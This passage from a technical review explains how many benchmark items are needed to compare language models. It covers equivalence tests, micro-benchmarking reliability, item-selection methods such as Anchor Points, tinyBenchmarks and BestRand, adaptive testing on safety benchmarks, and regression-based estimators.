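A non-significant gap doesn't show that two models are equally good. Someone who compresses a model to make it cheaper to run may want to show that its accuracy has changed by less than two points. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses an equivalence test, which requires the 90% interval for the gap to lie entirely within that two-point margin. If the true gap is zero and the two versions differ on 10% of items, the standard formula gives about 2,100 items for 80% power.

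### Several answers per item

Running each item several times helps more when comparing two models than when measuring one. Repeats reduce the randomness in each model's answers but not the variance between items. In a paired comparison, most of the variance between items cancels out, so the randomness in answers makes up more of the remaining variance.

Wang illustrates this with the 164 problems of HumanEval. For two models that score near 50%, the smallest significant gap is 11 points in an unpaired comparison and 8 points in a paired one. It falls to between 2 and 4 points when the evaluator also averages many answers to each problem. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared training runs that started from the same checkpoint, and the standard error from the choice of items was about a sixth of the standard error from randomness in the models' answers.

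Miller's advice that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions comes from a similar calculation, which gives 969 items for a three-point gap. The calculation mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9. Its stated assumptions give 1/12, which reduces the requirement to 727 items. It also assumes that scores have no randomness. With one right-or-wrong answer per item, 1,000 items are enough for a three-point gap only if the models differ on less than about 12% of them.

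### When the right order is enough

Small test sets are often meant only to rank models as the full benchmark would. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how often these sets succeed. They used saved results from public leaderboards: 366 models on MMLU (10,631 items from 47 subjects), 447 on MMLU-Pro, 409 on BIG-Bench Hard (5,761 reasoning items) and 420 on GPQA (448 science questions).

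In each of 50 trials, the researchers randomly split every benchmark in half, chose 10 to 1,000 items from one half (at most 200 for GPQA), and kept the other half for a later check. They also drew 300 reference models and 50 target models at random. Four methods, including Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks, used the reference models' results to choose items. Two others drew items at random, one regardless of subject and the other equally from each subject.

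They then grouped all pairs of target models by their accuracy gap on the half the items came from, using half-point steps. For each group, they calculated how often the better model also scored higher on the small set. Their Minimum Detectable Accuracy Difference is the smallest gap at which this happens at least 80% of the time. A tie on the small set counts as a failure, which makes very small random samples look worse. For example, two models that are two points apart and differ on 20% of items will tie on about 29% of random ten-item tests.

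With ten items, the best method, Anchor Points, reliably ordered two models only if their scores differed by at least 3 points on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro or 6.5 on GPQA. For BIG-Bench Hard, the required gap is 6 points in the paper's main text but 4 in its abstract. On MMLU, the required gap was 12.5 points with tinyBenchmarks and 20 with random items.

More items narrowed the differences between methods. With 100 items from MMLU-Pro, the detectable gap was 4.4 points for random items and 3.7 for both Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks. With 250 items (200 on GPQA), the detectable gap was two points or less for every method, and random items were competitive. With 1,000 items, Anchor Points performed worst. Adding reference models generally helped less than running even slightly more items.

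A small set of items can rank models well even when its score estimates are poor. If it overestimates two models by five points each, their order doesn't change. With 100 items from MMLU-Pro, Anchor Points estimated scores less accurately than random selection but could detect smaller gaps between models.

The study also looked at 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method needed a gap of at least five points to rank two models dependably, and 51% of the pairs were closer than that. Yauney and colleagues conclude that these comparisons are unlikely to be preserved. The small set will still put many of these pairs in the right order, but less dependably. Even with 1,000 items, most methods needed a gap of two points, and 21% of the pairs were closer than that.

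They used the half they had kept aside to check whether the order also holds on new items. When the small set came from the benchmark as a whole, the detectable gap rose by at most half a point, most clearly on GPQA. When they chose items separately within each MMLU-Pro subject, it rose by an average of 1.2 points for random items, 1.1 for tinyBenchmarks and 0.4 for Anchor Points. Random items can't overfit the reference models' results, so their increase must come from the difference between the two halves. The similar increase for tinyBenchmarks is therefore little evidence of overfitting.

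With 100 items chosen this way, every method could detect a five-point gap on the new items. Only 6.9% of comparisons between a small model (6 to 8 billion parameters) and a large one (68 to 72 billion) involved a gap smaller than five points. The share was 33.3% for comparisons between two small models and 35.7% for comparisons between two large ones.

These thresholds are much lower than the power formula's because the right order 80% of the time is a much weaker requirement than a significant difference 80% of the time. For the right order, the true gap has to be only 0.84 standard errors from zero, not 2.80, so the multiplier falls from 7.85 to 0.71:

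$$k \approx \frac{0.71\,(q-g^2)}{g^2}.$$

For a two-point gap and a q of 0.2, the formula gives about 350 items, compared with 3,900 for a statistically significant difference. The formula roughly matches the experiment by Yauney and colleagues. For 100 random items, it predicts a detectable gap of 3.8 points, and they measured 4.4.

With 350 items, the standard error is 2.4 points, which is larger than the gap between the two models, and about one in five pairs with that gap will be tied or ranked in the wrong order. That may be acceptable for choosing between two training checkpoints when a mistake would do little harm, but it is far too unreliable to support a public claim that one model is better.

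### Why a high rank correlation can mislead

Papers on small test sets often report how well the small set's ranking of many models agrees with the full set's ranking. One common measure is Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. As Bowyer and colleagues note, the share of pairs of models in the wrong order is (1 − τ)/2. A τ of 0.9 therefore means that 5% of pairs are in the wrong order, and those may be the pairs that matter.

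A small test can have a high rank correlation even if it picks the worse model in every close comparison. For example, 20 models might form ten pairs, with one point between the models in each pair and five points between one pair and the next. If the test orders the models within every pair wrongly but gets all other comparisons right, only 10 of the 190 possible comparisons are wrong. Kendall's τ is then 0.89, and Spearman's correlation, another common measure, is 0.98.

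Real benchmarks show a milder version of this. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) reports an average τ of 0.89 between the ranking of its top ten models on a random half of its 899 items and their ranking on the full set. The leading model stayed first in 94% of the draws. Even with all 899 items, the benchmark could not statistically separate models less than about two points apart. The correlation is also somewhat inflated because each half-sample is part of the full set it is compared with.

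Rank correlation also depends on which models are compared. *BenchScope* (2026) found a Spearman correlation of −0.64 between two benchmarks among 188 selected models, but a positive correlation across the whole leaderboard, largely because the mix of model sizes was different. Adding very weak models can raise the correlation without making the test better at separating strong ones. More items eventually settle the ranking, but *STRABLE* (2026) shows mathematically that with large benchmarks, the remaining disagreement depends only on the pair of models hardest to tell apart.

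### From the gap to the number of items

The table below applies the two formulas above to one planned comparison, with one answer per item and independent items drawn at random. Testing all 45 pairs among ten models makes false alarms more likely. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by 45, which raises the number of items needed for a significant difference to a little over twice the figure shown.

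An evaluator who only wants to compare full scores on a fixed benchmark can apply the finite-set correction here too, dividing the table's figure by one plus its ratio to N. For a benchmark of 1,000 items, this reduces the required sample from 1,700 items to about 630.

Published tables can list smaller detectable gaps than the formula gives. *Music I Care About* (2026) lists three points for 750 items, whereas the formula gives 4.6 points at a q of 0.2. The paper's tests compare models across ten random subsets of 750 items, so an evaluator who runs just one subset should expect less precision.

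| True gap | Significant, models differ on 10% of items | Significant, models differ on 20% | Significant, separate items for each model, scores near 60% | Right order 80% of the time, models differ on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 70 | 150 | 380 each | 14 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 1,500 each | 56 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,700 | 4,200 each | 160 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 | 9,400 each | 350 |
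| 1 point | 7,800 | 15,700 | 37,700 each | 1,400 |

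## Choosing the items at random or by selection

The sample sizes so far apply when the evaluator draws the items at random. If other models have already run on the whole benchmark, the evaluator can use their results to choose the items instead. Items chosen this way may represent the rest better than a random sample of the same size, especially when k is very small, but the plain average of the scores on them can be biased.

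### Random and stratified draws

For a uniform random draw, the evaluator numbers the N items, has a computer pick k of them without repeats, and runs the target model on those. Every item has the same chance of being picked, so the unweighted average score on the sample is an unbiased estimate of the average over all N items. This holds for any model, including one that behaves unlike any earlier model. Fixing the random seed in advance stops the evaluator from redrawing until the score looks right.

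A stratified draw first divides the items into groups, such as school subjects or types of harmful request, and then draws at random within each group. Suppose four-fifths of a large benchmark's items are easy and the rest are hard, and the target scores 90% on the easy items and 40% on the hard ones. Its score on the full benchmark is 80%. Drawing 100 items at random from the whole benchmark gives a standard error of 4.0 points. Drawing exactly 80 easy and 20 hard items at random lowers it to 3.5 points, which would take about 133 items without the grouping. If the target scored the same in both groups, stratifying would not reduce the standard error.

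Each group of items must have the same weight in the estimate as in the full score. Maia Polo and colleagues draw almost equal numbers of items from every subject and take a simple average, which suits benchmarks that count all subjects equally. In the example above, a simple average over 50 easy and 50 hard items would give about 65% instead of 80%. Multiplying the easy-item average by 0.8 and the hard-item average by 0.2, then adding the results, corrects this.

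### Anchor Points

Subjects are only a rough guide to which items resemble each other. Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, looked at how models respond instead. They ran 87 models and model–prompt combinations on six language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. For many pairs of items, a model that was confident in the right answer to one was also confident in the right answer to the other, so running a new model on both is largely redundant. Their method has four steps:

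1. Run at least ten reference models on all N items and record the probability each model gives to the correct answer.
2. For every pair of items, calculate how strongly these probabilities correlate across the reference models (after converting them to log-odds). The distance between the two items is one minus the correlation.
3. Choose k items as cluster centres so that the total distance from every item to its nearest centre is as small as possible.
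4. Run the target on the centres and average its results, weighting each centre by the share of items in its cluster.

The ten-item table contains only zeros and ones, so the distance between two items can be measured more simply, as the number of reference models whose scores on them differ. With k = 4, one of the best sets of centres is items 2, 5, 6 and 9. Item 2 also represents items 1 and 8, item 5 represents 4 and 7, item 6 represents 10, and item 9 represents 3, so the weights are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The weighted score is correct for models A and B, but it is 30% instead of 40% for C and 0% instead of 20% for D.

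The target gets items 2, 5 and 9 right and item 6 wrong, so its estimated score is 80%, while its full score is 60%. Item 3 would have been as good a centre as item 9, because the reference models have identical scores on both. The target fails item 3, so choosing item 3 instead would have given an estimate of 60%.

Vivek and colleagues designed the weighted score to rank models and tested it on that task. With ten randomly chosen reference models, they ranked the other 77 using 1 to 30 items. Kendall's τ averaged about 0.61 across these sample sizes, compared with 0.53 for random items. In a smaller test with seven reference models, anchor points ranked models worse than random items did on a set of obscure statistical facts (0.15 against 0.25), perhaps because correlations across so few models can arise by chance.

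The advantage of selected items over random ones also shrinks as the number of items, k, grows. In 19 of 30 comparisons, random items did as well as selected ones before k reached 100, and in five of those they then did better. The weighted score averages a model's confidence in the right answers, and this average ranks models in a slightly different order than accuracy does, even on the full set.

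### Item response theory and tinyBenchmarks

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it helps to score exams such as the SAT. Its common two-parameter version gives the probability that a model gets an item right as

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

where θ is the model's ability, b the item's difficulty and a its discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when a is 1 and 95% when a is 3.

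tinyBenchmarks (Maia Polo et al.) uses an item response model with between 2 and 15 kinds of ability, since an AI model can be good at law and bad at algebra. It fits this model to the reference models' results, which gives every item a difficulty and a discrimination for each kind of ability. It then clusters the items by these numbers, runs the target on the item nearest each cluster's centre, and weights the results by cluster size, as Anchor Points does. Two items can therefore share a cluster because they demand similar abilities, even if the reference models' scores on them differ by chance.

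To estimate the full score, they first estimate the target's ability from its k answers, keeping the item parameters fixed. The fitted model then gives a probability of success on every item that the target hasn't run. Adding these probabilities to the observed scores and dividing by N gives an estimate called p-IRT. With 100 items out of 14,000, more than 99% of the items in that estimate are predictions. The final estimator, gp-IRT, is the mix of observed answers and model-based estimate described earlier. The weight on the observed answers is

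$$\lambda = \frac{B^2}{\sigma^2/k + B^2},$$

where σ² is the typical variance of a model's item scores and B is the bias of p-IRT, which Maia Polo and colleagues approximate by fitting on some of the reference models and testing on the others. If σ² is 0.2 and B is three points, 100 random items get a weight of 0.31 and 400 get 0.64. For clustered items they assume half the standard error, which gives a weight of 0.64 with only 100 items.

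In results reported in 2024, this estimator missed a model's MMLU score by less than two points on average, using 100 chosen items. Across 99 test models, the error almost never exceeded four points, except for a model with a very low score. For a model scoring near 60%, the plain average needs about 400 random items to be as accurate. The result is dated, since the newest models in the test came out in January 2024. It also relied on about 300 reference models, far more than most evaluators have for their own benchmarks.

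Maia Polo and colleagues also tested 40 models specialized in fields such as code, biology and finance. Errors were clearly larger for these models when items were clustered directly by right and wrong answers, but only slightly larger when items were clustered by the fitted parameters. The method is weak for models that fail easy questions and solve hard ones, because their answers contradict the fitted difficulties. The researchers expected fast progress in AI to cause errors too, and advised refitting regularly with newer models.

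### Adaptive testing and fixed subsets for safety

An adaptive test chooses each item in light of the target's earlier answers. The usual criterion is Fisher information, which measures how much an item's result would narrow the estimate of ability:

$$I = a^2 P(1-P).$$

An item gives the most information about the target model's ability when it has high discrimination and the model has an even chance of passing it. At even odds, one item with a discrimination of 3 gives as much information as nine items with a discrimination of 1. An adaptive test starts with an average ability estimate, runs the most informative item, updates the estimate, and repeats until it has used k items.

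*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied this to six safety benchmarks, with results from 29 to 82 models each. A score of 1 means the model responded safely. On WMDP, which asks about biology relevant to weapons, a correct answer counts as unsafe.

They compared the adaptive test with fixed subsets, which are the same for every target, and tried five ways of choosing them:

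- Total Fisher takes the k items with the most information, added up over the reference models.
- Marginal Fisher adds one item at a time, always the one that most reduces the summed standard errors of the reference models' abilities.
- A variant of Marginal Fisher takes turns between four levels of difficulty.
- A simplified Anchor Points uses correlations between safe and unsafe responses, since many commercial models don't reveal probabilities.
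- A simplified version of DISCO, another selection method, takes the items on which the reference models are most evenly divided.

For each benchmark, they held out ten random models, fitted the item parameters and chose the subsets using the remaining models, and repeated this with 70 to 100 different splits. They measured only how closely the ranking of the held-out models matched their ranking on the full benchmark, not the error in the estimated scores. The table gives Spearman's correlation between the two rankings.

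| Benchmark (all items) | Items run | Adaptive | Fixed, Marginal Fisher | Random, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 (5,694) | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 (5,694) | 38 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic Red Team (1,000) | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (100) | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP, biology (1,273) | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench (400) | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
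| SafetyBench (11,435) | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Six well-chosen items from AIR-Bench rank models about as well as a few dozen random ones. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that the benchmark has few highly discriminating items, so the adaptive test soon runs out of them. On SafetyBench, random items reached 0.90 with about 556 items, but the adaptive test had not reached that level after 3,000. One likely reason is that only 19 models remained to fit two parameters for each of 11,435 items, so some items looked highly discriminating by chance and the adaptive test picked those first. This can't be the whole explanation, because WMDP had equally few models and the adaptive test did slightly better than random there.

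The ability scale is easy to misread when nearly all models are safe. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the prompts, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models nearly five units apart had safety scores of 95.7% and 99.9%, a difference of 42 responses in 1,000. Spagliardi and colleagues regard ability as a finer measure of safety, but an evaluator who needs a failure rate has to convert it back into predicted probabilities and average them over all the items.

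### The error that similar models share

When several models run on the same random items, an unusually easy set raises all their scores together. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, calculated how large this shared error is. Averaged over M models, the error equals the difference between how easy the subset is and how easy the benchmark is. If all models have the same item standard deviation σ, and every pair of models has the same correlation ρ between its item scores, the standard deviation of this shared shift over repeated draws is

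$$s = \sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k(N-1)}}\;\sigma\,\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}}.$$

For 100 items from a very large benchmark, with σ = 0.45 (a score of about 72%) and ρ = 0.4, s is 4.5 points for a single model, which is the ordinary standard error. It falls to 3.2 points for the average of five models and 3.0 for 20, but never below about 2.8, however many models the evaluator adds. If the models' results were unrelated, averaging over 100 models would reduce s to less than half a point.

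A shift with a standard deviation of 2.8 points exceeds five points in either direction in about 8% of draws. The mean absolute error over all the models can't be smaller than the shared shift, so it exceeds five points at least that often. In the same example with 50 models, the most common mean absolute error is about 3.0 points, but a few bad draws raise the average to 3.6. Ling and colleagues attribute the correlation to shared architectures, overlapping training data and training one model on another's answers. They acknowledge that equal correlations are a simplification, but their formulas closely match the errors they found by repeatedly drawing subsets of real benchmarks.

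### BestRand

Ling and colleagues' remedy, BestRand, draws many random subsets and keeps the one that looks most typical to a few cheap models, which they call probes. With their default settings and k = 100, it works as follows:

1. Draw a pool of 400 items at random (four times k, or the whole benchmark if that is smaller) and run five probe models on it.
2. Calculate each probe's average score on the pool.
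3. Draw 128 random subsets of 100 items from the pool. For each subset, subtract the probes' pool averages from their averages on the subset, square the five differences and add them up.
4. Keep the subset with the smallest total, run every target model on it, and report the plain average.

Step 3 reuses answers the probes have already given, so trying more subsets takes almost no extra compute. The probes answer 2,000 items in total, whereas running five reference models on a full 10,000-item benchmark would take 50,000 answers. Randomly chosen probes worked about as well as probes spread evenly over the range of scores, but using only weak models made the results worse.

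The pool is a random sample, so matching a subset to it can't correct the pool's own error. In the example above, the pool's shared shift has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If the probes captured everything else that the models share, the standard error for one target would fall from 4.5 to about 3.8 points, a reduction of 16%. Apart from the pool's shift, the remaining error is specific to each target, so it can't be measured with probes.

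Ling and colleagues tested BestRand on 70 benchmarks: 44 text, 16 multimodal and 10 agent benchmarks. On each one, they gave every method that uses other models' results the same five reference models, then measured errors on 5 to 20 other models. The table shows the mean absolute error, in points, on the text benchmarks for different subset sizes. ZipBench is a variant of tinyBenchmarks for cases with few reference models, and it adds artificial models to the data before fitting.

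| Method | 2% of items | 10% | 20% | 50% | Average of six sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 7.37 | 3.17 | 2.11 | 1.05 | 3.47 |
| BestRand | 6.27 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0.85 | 2.92 |
| ZipBench | 6.48 | 3.03 | 2.02 | 1.10 | 3.23 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 7.45 | 3.26 | 2.26 | 1.45 | 3.65 |
| Anchor Points | 7.68 | 6.78 | 6.41 | 4.72 | 6.52 |

BestRand's average error is 16% lower than that of random items. On the other benchmarks it is 11% to 12% lower, falling from 3.24 to 2.87 points on those with images and other media and from 6.14 to 5.43 points on those for agents. BestRand was also half as likely as random items, ZipBench or tinyBenchmarks to have an error above random sampling's average or among random sampling's worst 30%. SparseEval, a regression method covered in the next section, had much larger errors than any method in the table.

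These sizes are percentages, so 2% is 281 items for MMLU but only one for a set of 60 competition maths problems. Very small samples therefore dominate the averages, and neither 2.92 nor 3.47 is the error to expect from 100 items.

Having only five reference models also puts the methods that learn from them at a disadvantage. Anchor Points barely improves between 2% and 20%, probably because each item can have only 32 different patterns of right and wrong answers across five models. Once every pattern has a centre, extra centres add almost nothing. When Ling and colleagues supplied up to 1,000 models on 12 of the benchmarks, the learning methods improved and BestRand was only comparable to the best of them. BestRand's advantage over random items persisted when the target models came from new families or later dates, a test covered in a later section.

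BestRand barely improves rankings. On the text benchmarks, its average Spearman correlation was 0.922, compared with 0.921 for random items. This fits the theory, since a shift shared by all models doesn't change their order.

### What selection gains and what it costs

Selection helps most when k is in the single digits or low tens, as with the six AIR-Bench items and the ten-item MMLU tests by Yauney and colleagues. Most of this advantage is gone by 100 items. Selection also seems to need many reference models to give accurate scores. With about 300 reference models, tinyBenchmarks did as well as four times as many random items, but with five it did slightly worse than random items.

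Unless the reference data is already public, someone has to pay to collect it. Running ten reference models on a 10,000-item benchmark takes 100,000 answers. BestRand uses only 2,000 probe answers, but the same money could fund a larger random sample. At k = 100, random sampling would need about 41 more items per target to reduce its error by 16%. If a probe answer costs as much as a target answer, BestRand therefore saves money only after about 50 target models, or after five if a probe answer costs a tenth as much.

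Choosing items by their wording avoids this problem, but it does not work well. Ling and colleagues tried four such methods on six benchmarks and often got much larger errors than with random items. When Vivek and colleagues clustered items by the meaning of their text, the average τ was 0.33, compared with 0.53 for random items.

Selection can also bias the plain average. Vivek and colleagues point out that methods that look for discriminating items tend to leave out very easy and very hard ones. Suppose models average 90% on a benchmark and the evaluator runs only the items that half the reference models pass. An average model will then score about 50%. An adaptive test keeps choosing items that the target model has about even odds of passing, so a strong and a weak model can both score near 50%. Their estimated abilities still differ, because the strong model faced harder items.

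Weighting by cluster size removes the bias only if the target model's scores on the cluster centres match, on average over the clusters, its scores on the items they represent. Results from the reference models can make this plausible but can't guarantee it for a new model. The usual interval formulas don't apply to items selected this way, because those formulas describe how scores vary between random draws. These problems are smaller for BestRand, which chooses among random subsets and penalizes those that are too easy as much as those that are too hard. Its unweighted average should therefore have little bias, and the usual interval is probably slightly too wide.

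## Linear and flexible estimators that use other models' results

An evaluator can also draw the items at random, then use other models' results to turn the target model's k scores into a better estimate than their plain average. These methods all fit a rule to existing results, but they differ in what counts as a data point, which inputs the rule takes and what form it can have.

### Ridge regression on the item scores

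The simplest rule is the regression introduced earlier, which predicts a model's full score from its k item scores and is fitted with one data point per reference model. Ordinary least squares picks the constant and the k weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. In the ten-item table, where the target has run items 2, 5, 7 and 9, more than one set of weights does this. Two different rules fit models A to D exactly, but one predicts a full score of 80% for the target and the other predicts 60%.

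Ridge regression breaks such ties by penalizing large weights. It minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(y_i-w_0-\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j x_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the full score of reference model i, $x_{ij}$ is its score on item j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the rule for the ten-item table is 30% plus 10 points for each of the four items that a model gets right. The target got three right, so its estimate is 60%, which happens to be correct. With a penalty close to zero the estimate would be 70%, because items 5 and 7 have identical columns and ridge splits the weight evenly between them. With an enormous penalty all the weights would vanish and the estimate would be 50%, the mean of the reference models. The penalty therefore controls how far the target's answers can move the estimate away from that mean.

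This caution makes estimates worse for the strongest and weakest models. With λ = 1, the rule gives model A 70% instead of 80% and model D 30% instead of 20%. Bowyer and colleagues saw the same pattern on real benchmarks with a related method, whose estimates were too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest.

Evaluators usually choose λ by cross-validation. They split the reference models into groups, fit the rule with several values of λ on all but one group, and measure the errors on the group left out. They repeat this with each group left out in turn and keep the value with the lowest average error.

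Ridge regression can improve on the plain average even when the items are random. If every reference model scores ten points higher on the sample than on the full benchmark, the fitted rule subtracts those ten points. It can also give more weight to items that separate strong models from weak ones. But the rule isn't constrained to match the target's own average, so it could differ from the exact full score even if an evaluator ran all N items.

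### The augmented estimator

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), also introduced earlier, has one data point per item instead. For each target model, the evaluator fits a separate ridge regression to the k items that the target has run, then uses it to predict the target's score on every item in the benchmark from the reference models' scores. If $\bar{s}$ is the plain average, and $\bar{g}_{\text{run}}$ and $\bar{g}_{\text{rest}}$ are the average predictions for the items that the target has and hasn't run, the estimate is

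$$\hat{s}=\bar{s}+\frac{N-k}{N}\left(\bar{g}_{\text{rest}}-\bar{g}_{\text{run}}\right).$$

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the target answers 60% of a random sample of 50 correctly. The predictions average 0.64 on those 50 items and 0.58 on the other 950. The sampled items look six points easier than the rest, so the plain average is probably too high. The estimate is 0.60 + 0.95 × (0.58 − 0.64), or about 0.543.

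The correction depends on how the evaluator predicts the sampled items. If a ridge regression has an unpenalized constant, its predictions for the items it was fitted on average exactly the observed score, here 0.60. The correction would then be only 0.95 × (0.58 − 0.60), and the estimate would be 0.581. Predicting each sampled item from a fit that leaves it out avoids this reuse of the data.

The correction adds little bias even when the predictions are poor. Over repeated random draws, predictions fixed in advance have the same average on the sampled items as on the full benchmark, so the correction averages zero. This is only approximately true when the evaluator fits the predictor on the sample, but the remaining bias disappears as k grows. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the corrected estimator as consistent.

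How much it helps depends on the correlation ρ between the predicted and actual item scores. By the formula they cite, the variance falls by a share of up to

$$\frac{\rho^2}{1+k/N}.$$

With 50 of 1,000 items and a correlation of 0.7, the variance falls by 47% and the standard error by 27%.

No correction of this kind can remove luck specific to the target. A simple predictor for the ten-item table is the share of reference models that solve each item. These shares average 50% both on the four items the target ran and on the other six, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 75%. The target happened to do well on four items that were typical for the other models.

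### Eleven methods on nineteen benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested both estimators against nine other methods. Their data covered six benchmarks from HELM Lite, five language-understanding tasks from the GLUE suite, seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and ImageNet, a set of 50,000 images to classify. Each benchmark had between 83 and 448 models. In the main experiment, they randomly assigned three-quarters of the models to be reference models and the rest to be targets, so the two groups differed only by chance. They repeated this 100 times. The table gives the mean absolute error in points, averaged over the 19 benchmarks.

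| Method | k = 50 | k = 100 | k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, random items | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Ridge, random items | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Ridge, best of 10,000 random subsets | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| AIPW, random items | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Items and linear weights optimized together | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Lasso | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Matrix completion by principal components | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
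| Anchor Points, cluster weights | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Anchor Points, linear regression | 3.6 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| tinyBenchmarks, p-IRT | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| tinyBenchmarks, gp-IRT | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

With 50 random items, switching from the plain average to ridge lowered the error by an average of 37% per benchmark. Searching 10,000 subsets for the best items raised the reduction only to 42%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice of items matters much less than the rule that turns their scores into an estimate. Ridge is also fast to fit, taking 0.02 seconds on ImageNet, while gp-IRT took 29 minutes.

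Two of the linear methods became less competitive as k grew. Lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute weights instead of their squares, so most weights become exactly zero and the items with non-zero weights form the subset. It can select at most M items, where M is the number of reference models, and M was only 62 to 83 on 12 of the 19 benchmarks. This probably explains why Lasso had lost its advantage by k = 200. The regression version of Anchor Points predicts every remaining item from the chosen ones, and its error rose from 3.4 to 4.1 points between 100 and 200 items. Overfitting is a likely cause, because its formula has no penalty and 200 inputs outnumbered the reference models on most benchmarks. Overfitting can't be the only cause, though, because the method still did well on ImageNet and on another large benchmark, MNLI.

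AIPW's advantage over the plain average also shrank, from 30% with 50 items to 12% with 200. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the k/N term in the variance formula. For a benchmark of 1,000 items, the median size in the study, that term would lower the advantage only from 30% to about 26%, so something else must contribute.

### Is it better to run twice as many items?

Zhang and colleagues' results contradict their preprint's claim that the plain average beats every other method if it gets twice as many items, even when reference and target models are alike. In their table, the plain average with 100 items missed by 3.3 points, while ridge with 50 items missed by 2.9 and the best method by 2.7. AIPW and gp-IRT with 50 items tied with the plain average. On ImageNet, they report that AIPW with 50 items had a lower average error than the plain average with 100.

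The claim is closer to the truth for larger samples. The plain average missed by 2.1 points with 200 items, and the best method missed by 2.0 points with 100. The abstracts on the NeurIPS 2025 pages for the published version do not include the claim.

Reducing the error by 37% with random items alone would take about two and a half times as many items, or about 75 extra per target when k is 50. If the reference results already exist, the evaluator avoids running those extra items. If the evaluator would first have to run 62 models on 1,000 items, those 62,000 answers would be enough to give more than 800 target models 75 extra items each.

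### Kernel ridge regression

A linear rule gives an item the same weight regardless of the target's other answers. Bowyer and colleagues point out that two right answers together may say more, or less, about a model than the sum of the two. Kernel ridge regression with a quadratic kernel allows for this. It measures how similar two models i and j are on the k items by

$$K_{ij}=(\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j+1)^2,$$

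where $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the list of model i's item scores. For right-or-wrong scores, the product $\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j$ is the number of items that both models get right. The estimate for a target with scores $\mathbf{x}$ is a weighted sum of its similarities to the reference models:

$$\hat{s}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i+1)^2,\qquad \boldsymbol{\alpha}=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}.$$

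In the ten-item table, the target shares three right answers with A, two with B, one with C and none with D, so its similarities to them are 16, 9, 4 and 1. With λ = 1, the weights are about 2.0, 0.1, 5.0 and 6.4, and the estimate is 59%, nearly the same as with ordinary ridge.

This is equivalent to a penalized regression with one input for each item and one for each pair of items. With 50 items, that makes 1,275 inputs, 1,225 of them pairs, but the computation needs only one weight per reference model. Products of three or more items are also possible, though Bowyer and colleagues got their best results with pairs.

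They combined kernel ridge with an item-selection method called minimum redundancy maximum relevance. This method adds one item at a time, preferring items whose scores are strongly related to the full score and weakly related to the scores on items already chosen. In tests with right-or-wrong scores, the combination had the lowest errors of all methods when there were 30 or 50 reference models. With very few reference models, the choice of items became unreliable and gp-IRT had lower errors. Kernel ridge also improved the estimates from items that Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks had chosen, which supports Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the estimator matters more than the items.

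### A small neural network

*SparseEval* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the weighted sum with a four-layer neural network. The inputs are again the k item scores, and the output is the full score. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, and every layer except the last then applies a simple nonlinear function to them, which lets the network fit relations of almost any shape. The network is trained by gradient descent, which adjusts its weights in many small steps to reduce the error on the reference models.

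The network also helps choose the items:

1. Start with k items, either random ones or cluster centres, depending on which work better on a set of validation models.
2. Train a network on these items and record by how much it overestimates or underestimates each reference model.
3. Remove the item to which the network's error is least sensitive. Add the outside item whose pattern of right and wrong answers lines up most closely with the recorded errors.
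4. After ten such swaps, train the final network.

The researchers collected results for about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on six benchmarks and set aside 200 of the models for validation and testing. With 100 items, the mean absolute error ranged from 0.8 points on HellaSwag and MMLU to 1.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. For gp-IRT, it ranged from 1.8 to 2.4 points.

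Most of this accuracy comes from the network and its training data, not from the swaps. With 100 random items and no swaps, the network's error on MMLU was 0.85 points, compared with 0.84 for the full method. The swaps helped more with 20 items, where they lowered the error from 2.2 to 1.7 points.

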